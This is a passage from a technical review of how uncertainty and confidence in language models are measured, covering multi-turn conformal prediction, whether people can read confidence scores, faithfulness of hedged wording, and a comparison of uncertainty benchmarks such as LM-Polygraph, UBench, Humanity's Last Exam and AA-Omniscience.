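However, models may not follow that rule. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) varied the penalty stated in the prompt and found that models kept giving wrong answers even when the penalty for an error far exceeded the reward for a right answer. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* reviews earlier work in which an instruction to abstain changed behavior more than the size of the penalty did. A test of a confidence score should therefore apply the threshold outside the model. Abstention benchmarks separately test whether the model itself refuses at the right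 times.

### When later turns depend on earlier answers

In a conversation, the prompt for the third turn contains the model's answer from the second, so the turns are not exchangeable, and a threshold set on individual turns can miss its target coverage. Suppose prediction sets contain the true answer 95% of the time after a right answer and 60% of the time after a wrong one. If six in seven of the calibration turns followed a right answer, coverage would be 90%. If users then asked harder questions, so that only three in five turns followed a right answer, coverage would drop to 81%.

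An agent's own decisions can cause the same shift because, as Lin and colleagues point out, they change the distribution of later states. They also note that whether a step was correct may depend on the outcome of the whole task.

A common remedy is to calibrate on whole sequences. *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) does this for a system that translates instructions into logical formulas by answering a series of dependent questions. *Adaptive Stopping for Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (2026) treats each question with all its turns as one example, and its prediction sets can include "Can't Answer" for cases where no turn gives the right answer. Exchangeability then has to hold between conversations, which is more plausible, but 1,000 turns from ten-turn conversations provide only 100 calibration examples.

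Covering a whole sequence is also a stricter goal than covering each step separately. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) counts a trajectory as covered only if the set at every step contains the true label. If ten steps each have 90% coverage and their errors are independent, about 35% of trajectories are covered. Raising coverage to 99% at each step ensures at least 90% for the trajectory, even if the errors are related, but makes the sets larger.

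Stopping early creates another problem. In *From Debate to Decision* (2026), several models debate a question over several rounds, and the guarantee holds for any round chosen in advance. It does not extend to the natural policy of stopping as soon as the set contains a single answer, because the choice of round then depends on the sets.

### Using set size to choose questions

*Conformal Information Pursuit for Interactively Guiding Large Language Models* (Chan, Ge and colleagues, 2025) uses the size of the prediction set to choose a model's next question. At each turn, the method estimates the average size of the set after each possible question and asks the question with the smallest average. If eight animals are still possible, a question that splits them evenly leaves four. Asking "Is it a zebra?" leaves one animal an eighth of the time and seven otherwise, an average of 6.25.

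Chan and colleagues set one threshold for each conversation length, using random questions or questions that a model proposed when prompted directly. The coverage guarantee is therefore an average over the conversation histories those questions produce, and it doesn't strictly apply to the histories that the method creates by choosing its own questions. A guarantee for the exact history so far would be ideal, but there are too many histories to set a threshold for each. The 85 fixed questions in one of the experiments allow more than 600,000 sequences of three.

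One test of the method used Llama 3.1 8B in a game of 20 Questions with 20 animals. When the model wrote its own questions and received free-text answers, it identified 83% of the animals after an average of about 10.6 questions. A version that chose questions by entropy identified 65% after about 10.0. With yes-or-no answers, these success rates fell to 37% and 31%, respectively, while a method that plans several questions ahead identified 57%. With fixed questions, the uncertainty estimate based on set size fell during the game, but the entropy estimate stayed roughly level even though the model was gaining information.

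Coverage was less reliable. With the fixed questions, it came close to a 99% target but fell short of a 95% one. Chan and colleagues also tried the method on medical cases in which one model questions another that plays the patient. Coverage met its targets for internal medicine and pediatrics but not for neurology. They attribute the neurology shortfall to having only 36 calibration cases. At the 70% target used there, coverage with that few cases has a standard deviation of about seven percentage points even when exchangeability holds, so we can't tell from the shortfall alone whether the choice of questions also broke the guarantee.

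## Measuring whether people can interpret the scores

A confidence score can be calibrated and suitably cautious but still mislead the person who reads it. Shorinwa and colleagues want benchmarks to test interpretability as well, but they give no metric for it. Interpretability has at least three meanings, and each needs its own test.

| Meaning | Test | Metric |
|---|---|---|
| The score is on a readable scale | Show people a score and ask how many of 100 answers with that score would be right | Reading error: the average gap between their estimates and observed accuracy |
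| The score comes with a reason for the doubt | Use questions whose source of doubt is known and ask people to name it | Share named correctly, averaged over the sources |
| People act better when they see the score | Show the score to a random half of participants and record which answers everyone accepts | Reliance gap: share of right answers accepted minus share of wrong answers accepted |

Someone who accepts every answer has a reliance gap of 0, and someone who accepts 80% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones has a gap of 30 percentage points. If the gap is no larger for people who saw the score than for people who didn't, the score did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

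### Why raw scores mean little to a user

An answer's log-likelihood depends on its length as well as the model's confidence. If every token has probability 0.9, the log-likelihood is −1.05 for ten tokens and −10.5 for a hundred. Entropy has no fixed maximum. It is 0.69 for an even split between two answers and 4.6 for an even split among a hundred, so a user who sees 0.69 can't tell whether that is high.

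Putting a score on a scale from 0 to 1 doesn't make it a probability. If a developer divides entropy by its maximum and subtracts the result from 1, a model that puts 0.9 on Paris and 0.1 on London gets a score of 0.53, which looks like a coin toss. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) convert a word's log-probability into an uncertainty of 1 − exp(log-probability), so a word with a probability of 0.9 gets 0.1. That number is easy to read, but like any token probability, it also reflects doubt about wording. A score of 0.8 means "right eight times in ten" only after someone has fitted the scale to labeled answers, as Vashurin and colleagues did when they normalized scores.

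People can misread even a calibrated percentage. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight American chatbot users about confidence indicators. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, while others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked the answer, so they didn't need to. Several participants switched between meanings during the interview. Eight interviews can't show how common each misreading is, but they are a good reason to measure how often people misread a percentage before assuming that they understand it.

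### Explaining where the doubt comes from

Liu and colleagues note in their survey that users struggle to tell whether uncertainty comes from an ambiguous question, a gap in the model's knowledge or the randomness of sampling. One method they describe generates several clarified versions of a question and measures how much the answers differ. Its developers tested it on AmbigQA, where a good method should detect more ambiguity. This test measures whether the method identifies the source of the uncertainty, but not whether a user would understand the explanation.

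The question sets from Goloburda and colleagues would suit a test with users, because each set includes an ambiguous question and a clear one on the same subject. The average score should weight each source of uncertainty equally. Otherwise, a system that always attributed its uncertainty to ambiguity would do well on a dataset of mostly ambiguous questions. With two equally weighted sources, that system would score 50%, the same as chance.

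### What people infer from the wording

Most chatbots don't show a confidence score, so users judge confidence from the text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) measured how much information about the model's confidence is lost this way. The 301 participants each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers chose the questions from MMLU and TriviaQA to cover a wide range of model confidence.

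With the models' ordinary explanations, participants could barely tell right answers from wrong ones.

| Model and questions | AUROC of the model's internal confidence | AUROC of participants' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini, short answer | 0.781 | 0.592 |

The participants' estimates were also less well calibrated than the models' internal confidence, and on the multiple-choice questions they were mostly too high. Participants had little knowledge of their own to rely on. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time on the multiple-choice questions, and when they chose a different one, they were right less often than the model.

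A second experiment varied the stated confidence ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure") and the length of the explanation. People trusted the answers more when the stated confidence was higher, as they should. But they also trusted longer explanations more, without getting better at spotting errors. Average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the text gave only the answer and the confidence phrase.

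Steyvers and colleagues then estimated the effect of matching the wording to the model's internal confidence. They kept only the responses in which the two happened to match, and both calibration and AUROC improved. This result is promising, but it comes from a reanalysis of the same data rather than a new trial, and the models are several generations old.

Matching words to probabilities requires knowing what people take the words to mean. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compiled a table of 115 phrases from psychology studies, with an average of 336 human ratings per phrase. "Toss-up" has a value of 0.50 and "definite" 0.99. When they scored models' answers with these values, right answers ranked above wrong ones more often than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. The exception was GPT-4o on GSM8K, where the ranking was worse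 than chance.

When a model uses a word such as "possible", its answer is often more likely to be right than people infer from the word. Duan and colleagues therefore also gave each phrase a separate value, fitted to how often a model's answers containing it were right. The difference between this value and the one people assign to the phrase is a useful measure of reading error. If people take a phrase to mean a 40% chance of being right, but 80% of the answers containing it are right, they underestimate the accuracy of those answers by 40 percentage points.

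A table of English phrases won't work for every user. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that strong expressions of certainty made up 42% of GPT-4o's confidence markers in English and 80% in Mandarin, while most of its markers in Japanese were weak. How much people relied on the answers also varied by language.

### Whether a displayed score changes decisions

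Warren and colleagues ran an experiment with 5,151 American adults, each of whom saw one question and one reply. Some replies came with a high or low confidence indicator, such as "85%" or "30%". High-confidence indicators raised perceived accuracy from 3.62 to 3.77 on a five-point scale, about as much as the answer being right did. Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer affected their trust.

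The experiment paired both high and low confidence with right and wrong answers, so the indicators carried no information about correctness. It therefore shows that scores can influence people, but it could not test whether informative scores help them. After the reveal, trust fell more among people who had seen high confidence, which Warren and colleagues take as a reason to prefer conservative scores.

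Villavicencio and colleagues came closer to testing decisions. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions, each with a prewritten answer from GPT-4o mini. Half of the answers were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information, and the other groups saw uncertainty for the whole answer, for each reasoning step or for each word.

| Uncertainty shown for | Agreement with right answers | Agreement with wrong answers | Reliance gap |
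|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.7% | 51.7% | 31.0 points |
| The whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 21.5 points |
| Each reasoning step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 30.1 points |
| Each word | 88.6% | 57.3% | 31.3 points |

The gaps did not differ significantly, and neither did accuracy, which ranged from 62% to 66%. But people who saw uncertainty for each word agreed with the model more often overall, and those who saw it for each reasoning step did fewer web searches. Counting only whether people reacted to the scores would therefore not show whether the scores improved their decisions.

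Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the models' overconfident scores may explain the lack of improvement. The experiment can't distinguish bad scores from good scores that people misread, because it didn't select answers by the quality of their scores. A tester could separate the two cases by adding a group that sees scores known to be calibrated. The three displays also used different estimators and graphics, so the results don't isolate the effect of detail.

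In an earlier experiment that Villavicencio and colleagues cite, the first-person phrase "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than the impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." did.

### Whether the words match the model's own uncertainty

A hedge such as "I think" helps only if the model uses it when it is unsure. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, proposed a metric for this, called faithfulness:

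faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − internal confidence| over the claims in an answer

A model judge estimates decisiveness, which is the probability a reader would assign to the claim based only on its wording. Internal confidence is the share of 20 additional sampled answers that do not contradict the claim. If a model states without hedging that Obama was born in 1961 (decisiveness 1) but 8 of the 20 samples give another year, internal confidence and faithfulness are both 0.6.

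Yona and colleagues compare models using a score called cMFG, which averages faithfulness within each of ten ranges of internal confidence and then across the ranges. A model that always sounds certain gets 0.5. In their tests, Gemini and GPT models scored between 0.51 and 0.70, even with prompts that asked them to hedge.

However, a model can score above 0.5 without tracking its own uncertainty. If it worded every claim as a 50% chance, it would be off by 0.25 on average and score 0.75, higher than any of those models. The same weakness lets a constant predictor get a perfect ECE, so cMFG needs to be paired with a ranking measure.

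*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) added the rank correlation between decisiveness and internal confidence, which was weak for most of the 16 models tested. Average cMFG over ten datasets ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 when models weren't asked to hedge, and from 0.50 to 0.62 with the best simple prompt for each dataset. Prompts that told models to reflect on their own confidence raised faithfulness by up to 61%.

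Methods that improve calibration against accuracy did not reliably help. On PopQA, a set of questions about people and things that are often obscure, two such methods cut GPT-4o mini's cMFG from 0.57 to 0.13 and 0.21. The size of that drop is doubtful, because if the answers had covered the full range of internal confidence, even the worst possible wording would have been off by only 0.75 on average, and cMFG could not have fallen below 0.25. Scores this low suggest that some confidence ranges were empty, so testers should report how many answers each range contains.

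More recent work trains models to hedge. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) adds hedges to a model's own sampled answers and fine-tunes the model on the result, aiming to change its wording but not its answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) first trains a model to give each sentence a confidence score that matches its internal confidence. A second model then rewrites the text with hedges that fit the scores. Human raters preferred the result to the strongest alternative 96% of the time on average, for qualities such as naturalness and helpfulness, but this preference doesn't show that they interpreted the hedges correctly.

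Faithfulness also doesn't measure truth. GPT-4 repeated the same false claim about Google in every sample, so stating it firmly was perfectly faithful. Faithfulness can therefore supplement a calibration test but can't replace it.

### Judging a text by its reader's forecasts

*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024) evaluates a model's text by the forecasts a reader makes after reading it. The model writes a passage, and the reader uses it to assign probabilities to the possible answers to a related question. The text is linguistically calibrated for that reader if the reader's forecasts are calibrated. Scoring the forecasts with a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, can then measure the quality of the text.

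Suppose a model's claims about birthplaces are right 70% of the time. If it writes "probably born in Lyon" and the reader gives Lyon a probability of 0.7, the reader's expected Brier score is 0.21. If it states the birthplace without hedging and the reader believes it completely, the expected score is 0.30, which is worse. The tester doesn't have to decide what "probably" means, because the reader's forecast shows how they interpreted it.

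The score depends on the reader as well as the text, so every model's text should go to the same readers or to randomly assigned groups of them. Forecasts from people who haven't seen the text are a useful baseline, because readers who already knew the answer would make any text look good. If readers act when their forecast passes a threshold, their decisions can be evaluated with the same cost-weighted score used earlier for a system's decisions.

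### People or simulated readers

Variation between people is a bigger obstacle to including user studies in a benchmark than cost. At the rates they reported, Steyvers and colleagues paid their 301 participants about $2,100 in total. In comparisons involving percentages, however, Warren and colleagues found that initial trust differed between indicators by at most about 0.16 standard deviations. A simple comparison would need roughly 600 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small, and repeating that for every new model would soon become impractical.

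Using a language model as the reader is cheap and gives repeatable results, but the model may not interpret answers as people do. In *MetaFaith*, the best judge's ratings of hedged answers had a correlation of 0.665 with human ratings of the same hedges. The judging set-up from Yona and colleagues had a correlation of only 0.210 in that test, although its ratings had generally agreed with human survey data in their own test. The phrase values found by Duan and colleagues are also a reason for caution, because a simulated reader may interpret "possible" as the tested model does. The simulated reader may also already know the answer, unlike most human readers.

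Simulated readers are therefore good enough for frequent comparisons during development if a human study has checked them on the same kind of text. The study should check whether they reproduce known human errors as well as average human ratings. For example, people tend to trust longer explanations more, and a simulated reader that doesn't will miss a fault that affects real users. Final claims that a score helps people should still rest on an experiment with people.

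### Reading scores over several turns

The experiments above used separate questions. Participants in the study by Steyvers and colleagues judged 40 unrelated answers, those in the medical study judged eight, and those in the experiment by Warren and colleagues judged one. The interviews used a mock conversation with a high-confidence reply followed by a low-confidence one, but they explored people's opinions of the design and did not measure how people combined the two scores. GRACE, a quiz benchmark that reveals clues one at a time, compares people's calibration with models' but does not test how people interpret a model's score.

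Earlier turns probably affect how people interpret a score. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, trust fell by 1.4 points on a five-point scale when people who had seen a confidence indicator learned that the answer was wrong. After such an error, they might well interpret "85%" differently in the next turn. A tester could measure this by randomly giving participants a right or wrong first answer, telling them which it was, and then showing everyone the same second answer with the same score. The difference between the two groups' estimates would show how much people's interpretation of a score depends on the conversation so far.

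## Benchmarks built for uncertainty, and why none is standard

Several groups have built benchmarks that combine questions, grading and metrics so that others can run the same uncertainty test. Some compare estimators, which helps developers choose a confidence score. Others help developers choose a model by comparing models on one way of expressing doubt, such as a stated percentage or a refusal.

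### Benchmarks that compare estimators

**LM-Polygraph** covers the most methods. Vashurin and colleagues ran nearly 30 estimators on eleven tasks. Seven tasks use existing datasets: CoQA, TriviaQA, MMLU, GSM8K, two translation sets and one set of news articles to summarize. In the other four, models write biographies in English, Chinese, Arabic and Russian, and GPT-4 marks each claim as supported or not. GPT-4 agreed with human annotators on 98% of the English claims and 89% of the claims in other languages, although the English check covered only 97 claims. The main tests used two open models with 7 and 12 billion parameters and measured ranking with PRR.

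On the biographies, the best estimator was claim-conditioned probability (CCP), which is designed to exclude doubt that does not affect whether a claim is true. For each token, an entailment model sorts the likely alternatives into those that keep the meaning, those that contradict it and those that do neither, and CCP leaves out the last group. Suppose a model writes "Obama was born in" and then gives "1961" a probability of 0.6, "1962" 0.2 and "Hawaii" 0.2. "Hawaii" neither matches nor contradicts the year, so CCP scores "1961" at 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. For English biographies by Mistral 7B, CCP had an AUROC of 0.74, against 0.65 for the plain probability of the claim.

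LM-Polygraph also tests four ways of converting raw scores to a scale from 0 to 1. Linear scaling stretches the scores to fit the range, and quantile scaling replaces each score with its rank among earlier scores. The other two methods replace a score with the average quality of answers that had similar scores, using either bins or the order-preserving curve described earlier. These two had a smaller squared error between confidence and answer quality for almost every estimator, as expected, since only they are fitted to answer quality.

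**UBench** (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is designed to work with closed models and to need only one reply per question. Its 11,978 multiple-choice items come from 24 datasets. Each pairs a question with a proposed answer, which may be right or wrong, and the model picks one of ten ranges, from 0–10% to 90–100%, for its confidence that the answer is right. Of 20 models, GPT-4o had the best average over four calibration errors. Qwen2.5-72B had the lowest ECE, 13.0 points against 13.6 for GPT-4o, but came sixth on the average because the error in the worst bin counted as much as ECE.

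UBench has no ranking metric to penalize a model for giving every answer the same confidence. A model that always picked the range containing the overall share of right answers would have an ECE of at most 5 points, better than all 20 models tested. The task also differs from ordinary use, where a model has to judge an answer it has just produced.

*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) introduces the newest of these benchmarks, which covers **long-form scientific questions**. It contains 685,000 responses from 12 open models to multiple-choice and arithmetic questions. Average response length ranged from 286 tokens on simple word problems to 2,403 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. For multiple choice, each model labelled every option separately as correct or incorrect and wrote out its reasoning ten times per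 option.

They tested four estimators for calibration. Stated confidence clustered on a few high values, and P(True) was usually close to 0 or 1. CCP multiplies token scores together, so it shrank towards zero as responses got longer. If every token scores 0.99, a 1,000-token response scores about 0.00004. Only answer consistency, the share of the other samples that reached the same conclusion, rose in line with accuracy. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* had found similar calibration for short answers.

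The multiple-choice test probably makes answer consistency look better than it is, because it evaluates every sample, including those in the minority. Suppose that for every option, eight of the ten samples agree, and the majority is right 80% of the time. Those eight each get a confidence of 0.78, while the other two get 0.11 and are right 20% of the time. Answer consistency then looks well calibrated, even though it cannot distinguish easy questions from hard ones.

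Software for computing these scores is easier to find than an agreed test. *UQLM* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Python package that generates answers and scores them with sampling methods, token probabilities, model judges or a weighted mixture. The package includes no fixed questions or ranking. Users can tune the mixture on questions with known answers, but unless they supply a grader, the model grades its own answers, with the risk of matching errors described earlier.

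### Benchmarks that report confidence or refusal beside accuracy

**Humanity's Last Exam** (HLE) consists of 2,500 difficult questions written by nearly 1,000 subject experts. Each model gives an answer and a confidence, and o3-mini marks the answer (Scale AI, *Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025). The benchmark reports accuracy and root-mean-square calibration error, which squares the gap in each bin before averaging, so it gives large gaps more weight than ECE does.

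The Wikipedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* reproduces Scale AI's figures from February 2026. The last column below adds the two published figures, accuracy and calibration error. Average stated confidence cannot be higher than this sum, because the calibration error is at least as large as average confidence minus accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Highest possible average confidence |
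|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 50 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49 | 81% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 | 91% |
| GLM 4.5 | 8.3% | 79 | 87% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7% | 83 | 89% |

Gemini has a much lower calibration error than Llama, but its higher accuracy could explain the whole difference. Accuracy could also lower the calibration error of newer models. Anthropic's November 2026 announcement of Claude Fable 5.2 reports an HLE score of 74.2% with tools. If a model with that accuracy were 95% confident in every answer, its calibration error would be about 21 points, less than half of Gemini's, even though its confidence would not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Calibration errors for the models released in autumn 2026 do not appear to be public yet.

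Models with similar accuracy can still differ widely in calibration error. In Scale AI's August 2025 table, one model had an accuracy of 21.6% and a calibration error of 72, while another had 20.3% and 34. The second model's average confidence can't have been above 54%, so it expressed far more doubt than the first.

HLE's organizers considered a question only if several leading models got it wrong, which also makes models look overconfident. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 1,000 answers a confidence of 0.9 and gets 100 wrong. On a test built from those 100 questions, the model would have an accuracy of 0% and a calibration error of 90 points. The effect is strongest for the models used in the filtering and probably weaker for later ones. Wrong reference answers add to the apparent overconfidence. According to the *Humanity's Last Exam* article, the research organization FutureHouse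 estimated in 2025 that about 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect, and HLE's team partly replicated the finding.

**SimpleQA**, which OpenAI released in 2024, has 4,326 short factual questions and marks each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Its F-score is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. SimpleQA Verified, a 2025 successor from Google researchers, has 1,000 questions with cleaner labels. Azizi's tests showed that small models often fail on the original SimpleQA even with many attempts per question.

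**AA-Omniscience** also tests factual recall, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, but its score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with refusals counting as zero. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* ranking, Gemini 4 Carbon is first with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, so it must have answered about 22% of the questions wrong. The third-highest accuracy was 66%, and Gemini 4 Carbon was not in the top three, so it answered at most about 12% wrong.

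The two scoring rules can put models in opposite orders. Suppose Model A answers every question while Model B refuses half of them.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right, wrong, refused | 60%, 40%, 0% | 40%, 10%, 50% |
| SimpleQA's F-score | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| AA-Omniscience index | +20 | +30 |

Under AA-Omniscience's rule, a guess raises the expected score if it is more than 50% likely to be right. Under the F-score, the likelihood only has to exceed half the model's current score, so a model with an F-score of 0.5 gains from any guess that is more than 25% likely to be right. Neither rule suits applications where a model should answer only when it is at least 90% certain.

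AA-Omniscience also reports a hallucination rate, which is how often a model gave a wrong answer instead of refusing, among the questions it did not answer correctly. A model can keep this rate low by refusing almost every question. In an earlier edition of the Artificial Analysis ranking, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate, at 1%.

**AbstentionBench**, by Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), tests whether models decline to answer questions that they should not answer outright. It combines 20 datasets of questions with unknown answers, false premises, missing details and similar faults. Across 20 models, AbstentionBench found that training a model to reason made abstention worse by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science. Those models are now old, so the figure is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

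| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | What it tests | Metric | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM-Polygraph | Eleven tasks, from trivia to biographies | Mainly open, 7–13 billion parameters | Nearly 30 estimators | PRR; AUROC for claims | Token probabilities suit short answers, sampling suits long ones |
| UBench | Rating a proposed answer | 20 open and closed | Stated confidence range | Four calibration errors | Best ECE 13.0 points |
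| Müller and colleagues | Long answers in science and mathematics | 12 open | Four estimators | Calibration plots, ECE | Only answer consistency tracks accuracy |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions | Leading models | Stated confidence | Accuracy, calibration error | Errors of 46–83 points in the February 2026 figures above |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | Leading models | Refusal, stated confidence | F-score | Many questions beyond small models |
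| AA-Omniscience | Factual questions in 42 topics | Leading models | Refusal | Right minus wrong | Best score 54 |
| AbstentionBench | Questions with unknown answers or faults | 20 models up to 2025 | Refusal | Mainly share of faulty questions declined | Reasoning training made abstention 24% worse |

### Whether the benchmarks agree on the best estimator

Only LM-Polygraph and the benchmark from Müller and colleagues test enough of the same methods for a direct comparison.

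| Estimator | LM-Polygraph | Müller and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between samples | Strong, except on MMLU | The only calibrated method |
| P(True) | Usually no better than random | No link with accuracy |
| CCP | Best or joint best on biographies, strong on short answers | No link with accuracy |
| Stated confidence | Best on MMLU, weak on CoQA and TriviaQA | No link with accuracy, except in a few reasoning models |
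| Token probability | Strong on short answers | Unreliable in most instruction-tuned models |

Across these benchmarks, comparing sampled answers works well and P(True) works badly. In LM-Polygraph, P(True) had a negative PRR at every answer length. Sampling methods did worse on MMLU, probably because single-letter replies leave little to compare.

The disagreement over CCP comes from the task and the metric. Vashurin and colleagues applied it to single claims and fairly short answers, while Müller and colleagues multiplied its scores over hundreds or thousands of tokens. Even in LM-Polygraph, CCP's PRR fell from 0.63 on answers of three to six characters to 0.36 on those over 210. The metric matters because scores very close to zero are badly calibrated by definition but can still rank answers correctly. LM-Polygraph would rescale the scores before judging their calibration, while Müller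 and colleagues did not.

Differences between models explain much of the conflict over token probability. LM-Polygraph's main tests used base models, which are not trained to follow instructions. Müller and colleagues compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions on multiple-choice questions. Most of the tuned versions, except Mistral's, put almost all their probability on one option, whether or not it was right. Reasoning models varied by developer: DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 kept some probability on the alternatives, while gpt-oss and Magistral did not. LM-Polygraph's advice to use token probability for short answers therefore needs to be retested on any instruction-tuned model.

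How estimators rank also depends on the metric used to score the model's answers. On translation, LM-Polygraph found no clear winner when it measured quality with COMET, a metric designed for translations. When it used AlignScore, a general model that checks whether two texts agree, the entailment-based estimators were clearly ahead. AlignScore's training data included entailment examples, so it may make some of the same mistakes as those estimators. On summaries, one estimator did far better than all the others under ROUGE-L but not under AlignScore.

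The results for stated confidence are the most confusing. It did best on MMLU in LM-Polygraph, particularly with GPT-4o mini. UBench's version beat rival methods in most comparisons, but this is weak evidence because each comparison used three samples of only 100 questions from two datasets. Stated confidence did badly on long scientific answers, and SALT found it worse than token probability. Small changes to the prompt also affected the results. For one model, ECE was 23.2 with ten confidence ranges, 29.7 with five and 31.5 with twenty. In Scale AI's first published results on HLE, errors were above 80 points, partly because of how it selected the questions.

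### Why no standard has formed

**Access to the model.** Many commercial systems don't provide the token probabilities that some methods need, and some of LM-Polygraph's methods need examples of the model's training data. Müller and colleagues had to leave out the methods that need training data because, although all their models were open, the developers had not released the data. Wang and colleagues restricted UBench to what any closed model can do. A standard that requires token probabilities would exclude many of the models that people use, but one that uses only text would exclude some of the methods that perform best and take the least computation.

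Sampling enough responses to test uncertainty estimates can be expensive. UBench requires about 12,000 short replies per model. Müller and colleagues collected 10,000 long responses per model for each multiple-choice dataset, from only 250 questions. On GPQA, the reasoning version of Qwen3 averaged 6,827 tokens per response, which adds up to about 68 million tokens for one model on one dataset. Müller and colleagues halved the number of GPQA responses for another model because of the expense. A benchmark that every laboratory can afford would have to use fewer questions, fewer samples or shorter answers, and each choice favors some estimators over others.

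New models quickly make published results out of date. When AA-Omniscience launched, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the leading models scored only slightly above zero. In later editions the top score rose to 33 (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview), then 44 (GPT-6 Astra), and it is now 54 (Gemini 4 Carbon). The published results for LM-Polygraph and UBench come from models that are at least two years old. Their software still runs, but someone has to pay to repeat the tests. The benchmarks change too. HLE's public set shrank from 2,700 questions to 2,500 in 2025, and a 1,000-question version called HLE-Diamond has since come out.

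Even the rules for a single benchmark vary. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* exists because Scale AI's leaderboard excludes tools such as web search. Letting a model look up answers changes the test of its uncertainty, because the model no longer has to rely on memory.

Benchmarks for uncertainty also define success differently. A model can be calibrated without reliably giving its right answers more confidence than its wrong ones, and it can decline the right questions without stating any confidence. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, tests whether models answer easy questions correctly every time. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on single attempts but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across groups of four related prompts. This measures how dependable the answers are, and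 a model could do well on it without being able to recognize its errors.

Refusals are also hard to interpret. Claude Fable 5 declines some scientific questions because of its safety policy, whether or not it knows the answer. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the model scored 93.18% on the hardest GPQA questions when another Claude model answered the ones it refused, and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. The Claude results listed by AA-Omniscience also use such a fallback model. A test of uncertainty would need to separate refusals for safety from refusals for lack of knowledge, but the usual label, "not attempted", covers both.

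### The case for one standard, and the case against

Shorinwa and colleagues called for a common benchmark because researchers test each new estimator on their own choice of models, datasets and grading method. That choice can decide the result, as Ielanskyi and colleagues showed by varying the grading method. A common benchmark would prevent this and make weak comparisons easier to notice. Vashurin and colleagues complain that many papers leave out whole-answer probability, a simple baseline that often beats more elaborate methods on short answers.

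Müller and colleagues also argue that because generation is random, a difference between two teams' estimators may come from the responses if each team generates its own. Their framework therefore stores each response once and runs every estimator on the same text.

The main objection to a standard benchmark is that a single ranking would imply that one estimator is best overall, and the evidence so far suggests otherwise. Sampling does well on long answers but poorly on MMLU. Token probability does well with base models but often fails after instruction tuning. An overall average would mostly reflect how many tasks of each kind the organizers included. It could also steer research towards convenient tasks, and a fixed set of questions would be open to contamination and saturation.

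Most of the benefits of a standard come from shared responses, labels and baselines, while most of the harm comes from reducing the results to one number. A common format for publishing results would keep the benefits without requiring a single score. For each question, it would include the model version, the prompt, every sampled response, each judge's label and each estimator's raw score. Anyone could then apply a different metric or penalty for errors without paying for new responses. Researchers would have to save token probabilities when they collect the responses, because nobody can recover them after a developer withdraws a closed model. Methods that read a model's internal activations would still need the model, so researchers using the shared results could test those methods only on open models.

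## What existing conversation datasets leave out

LM-Polygraph includes one conversational dataset, CoQA, which several papers that propose new estimators also use. CoQA's questions come from real conversations, but researchers usually treat each question as a separate test.

### How uncertainty papers use CoQA

*CoQA* (Reddy, Chen and Manning, 2018) contains about 127,000 questions from 8,000 conversations in which one crowdworker asks another about a short passage. The conversations average 15 turns. In one, the questioner asks whether a woman called Jessica expects visitors on her birthday, then "How many?" and then "Who?"

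CoQA's shortest questions make little sense without the earlier turns. Reddy and colleagues gave people 300 questions of one or two words. Without the earlier turns, people's answers had an F1 score (word overlap with the reference answers) of 19.9. The score rose to 79.8 when they saw the previous turn and to 86.4 when they saw the whole conversation. CoQA therefore tests whether a model uses the history, though mostly the last turn or two.

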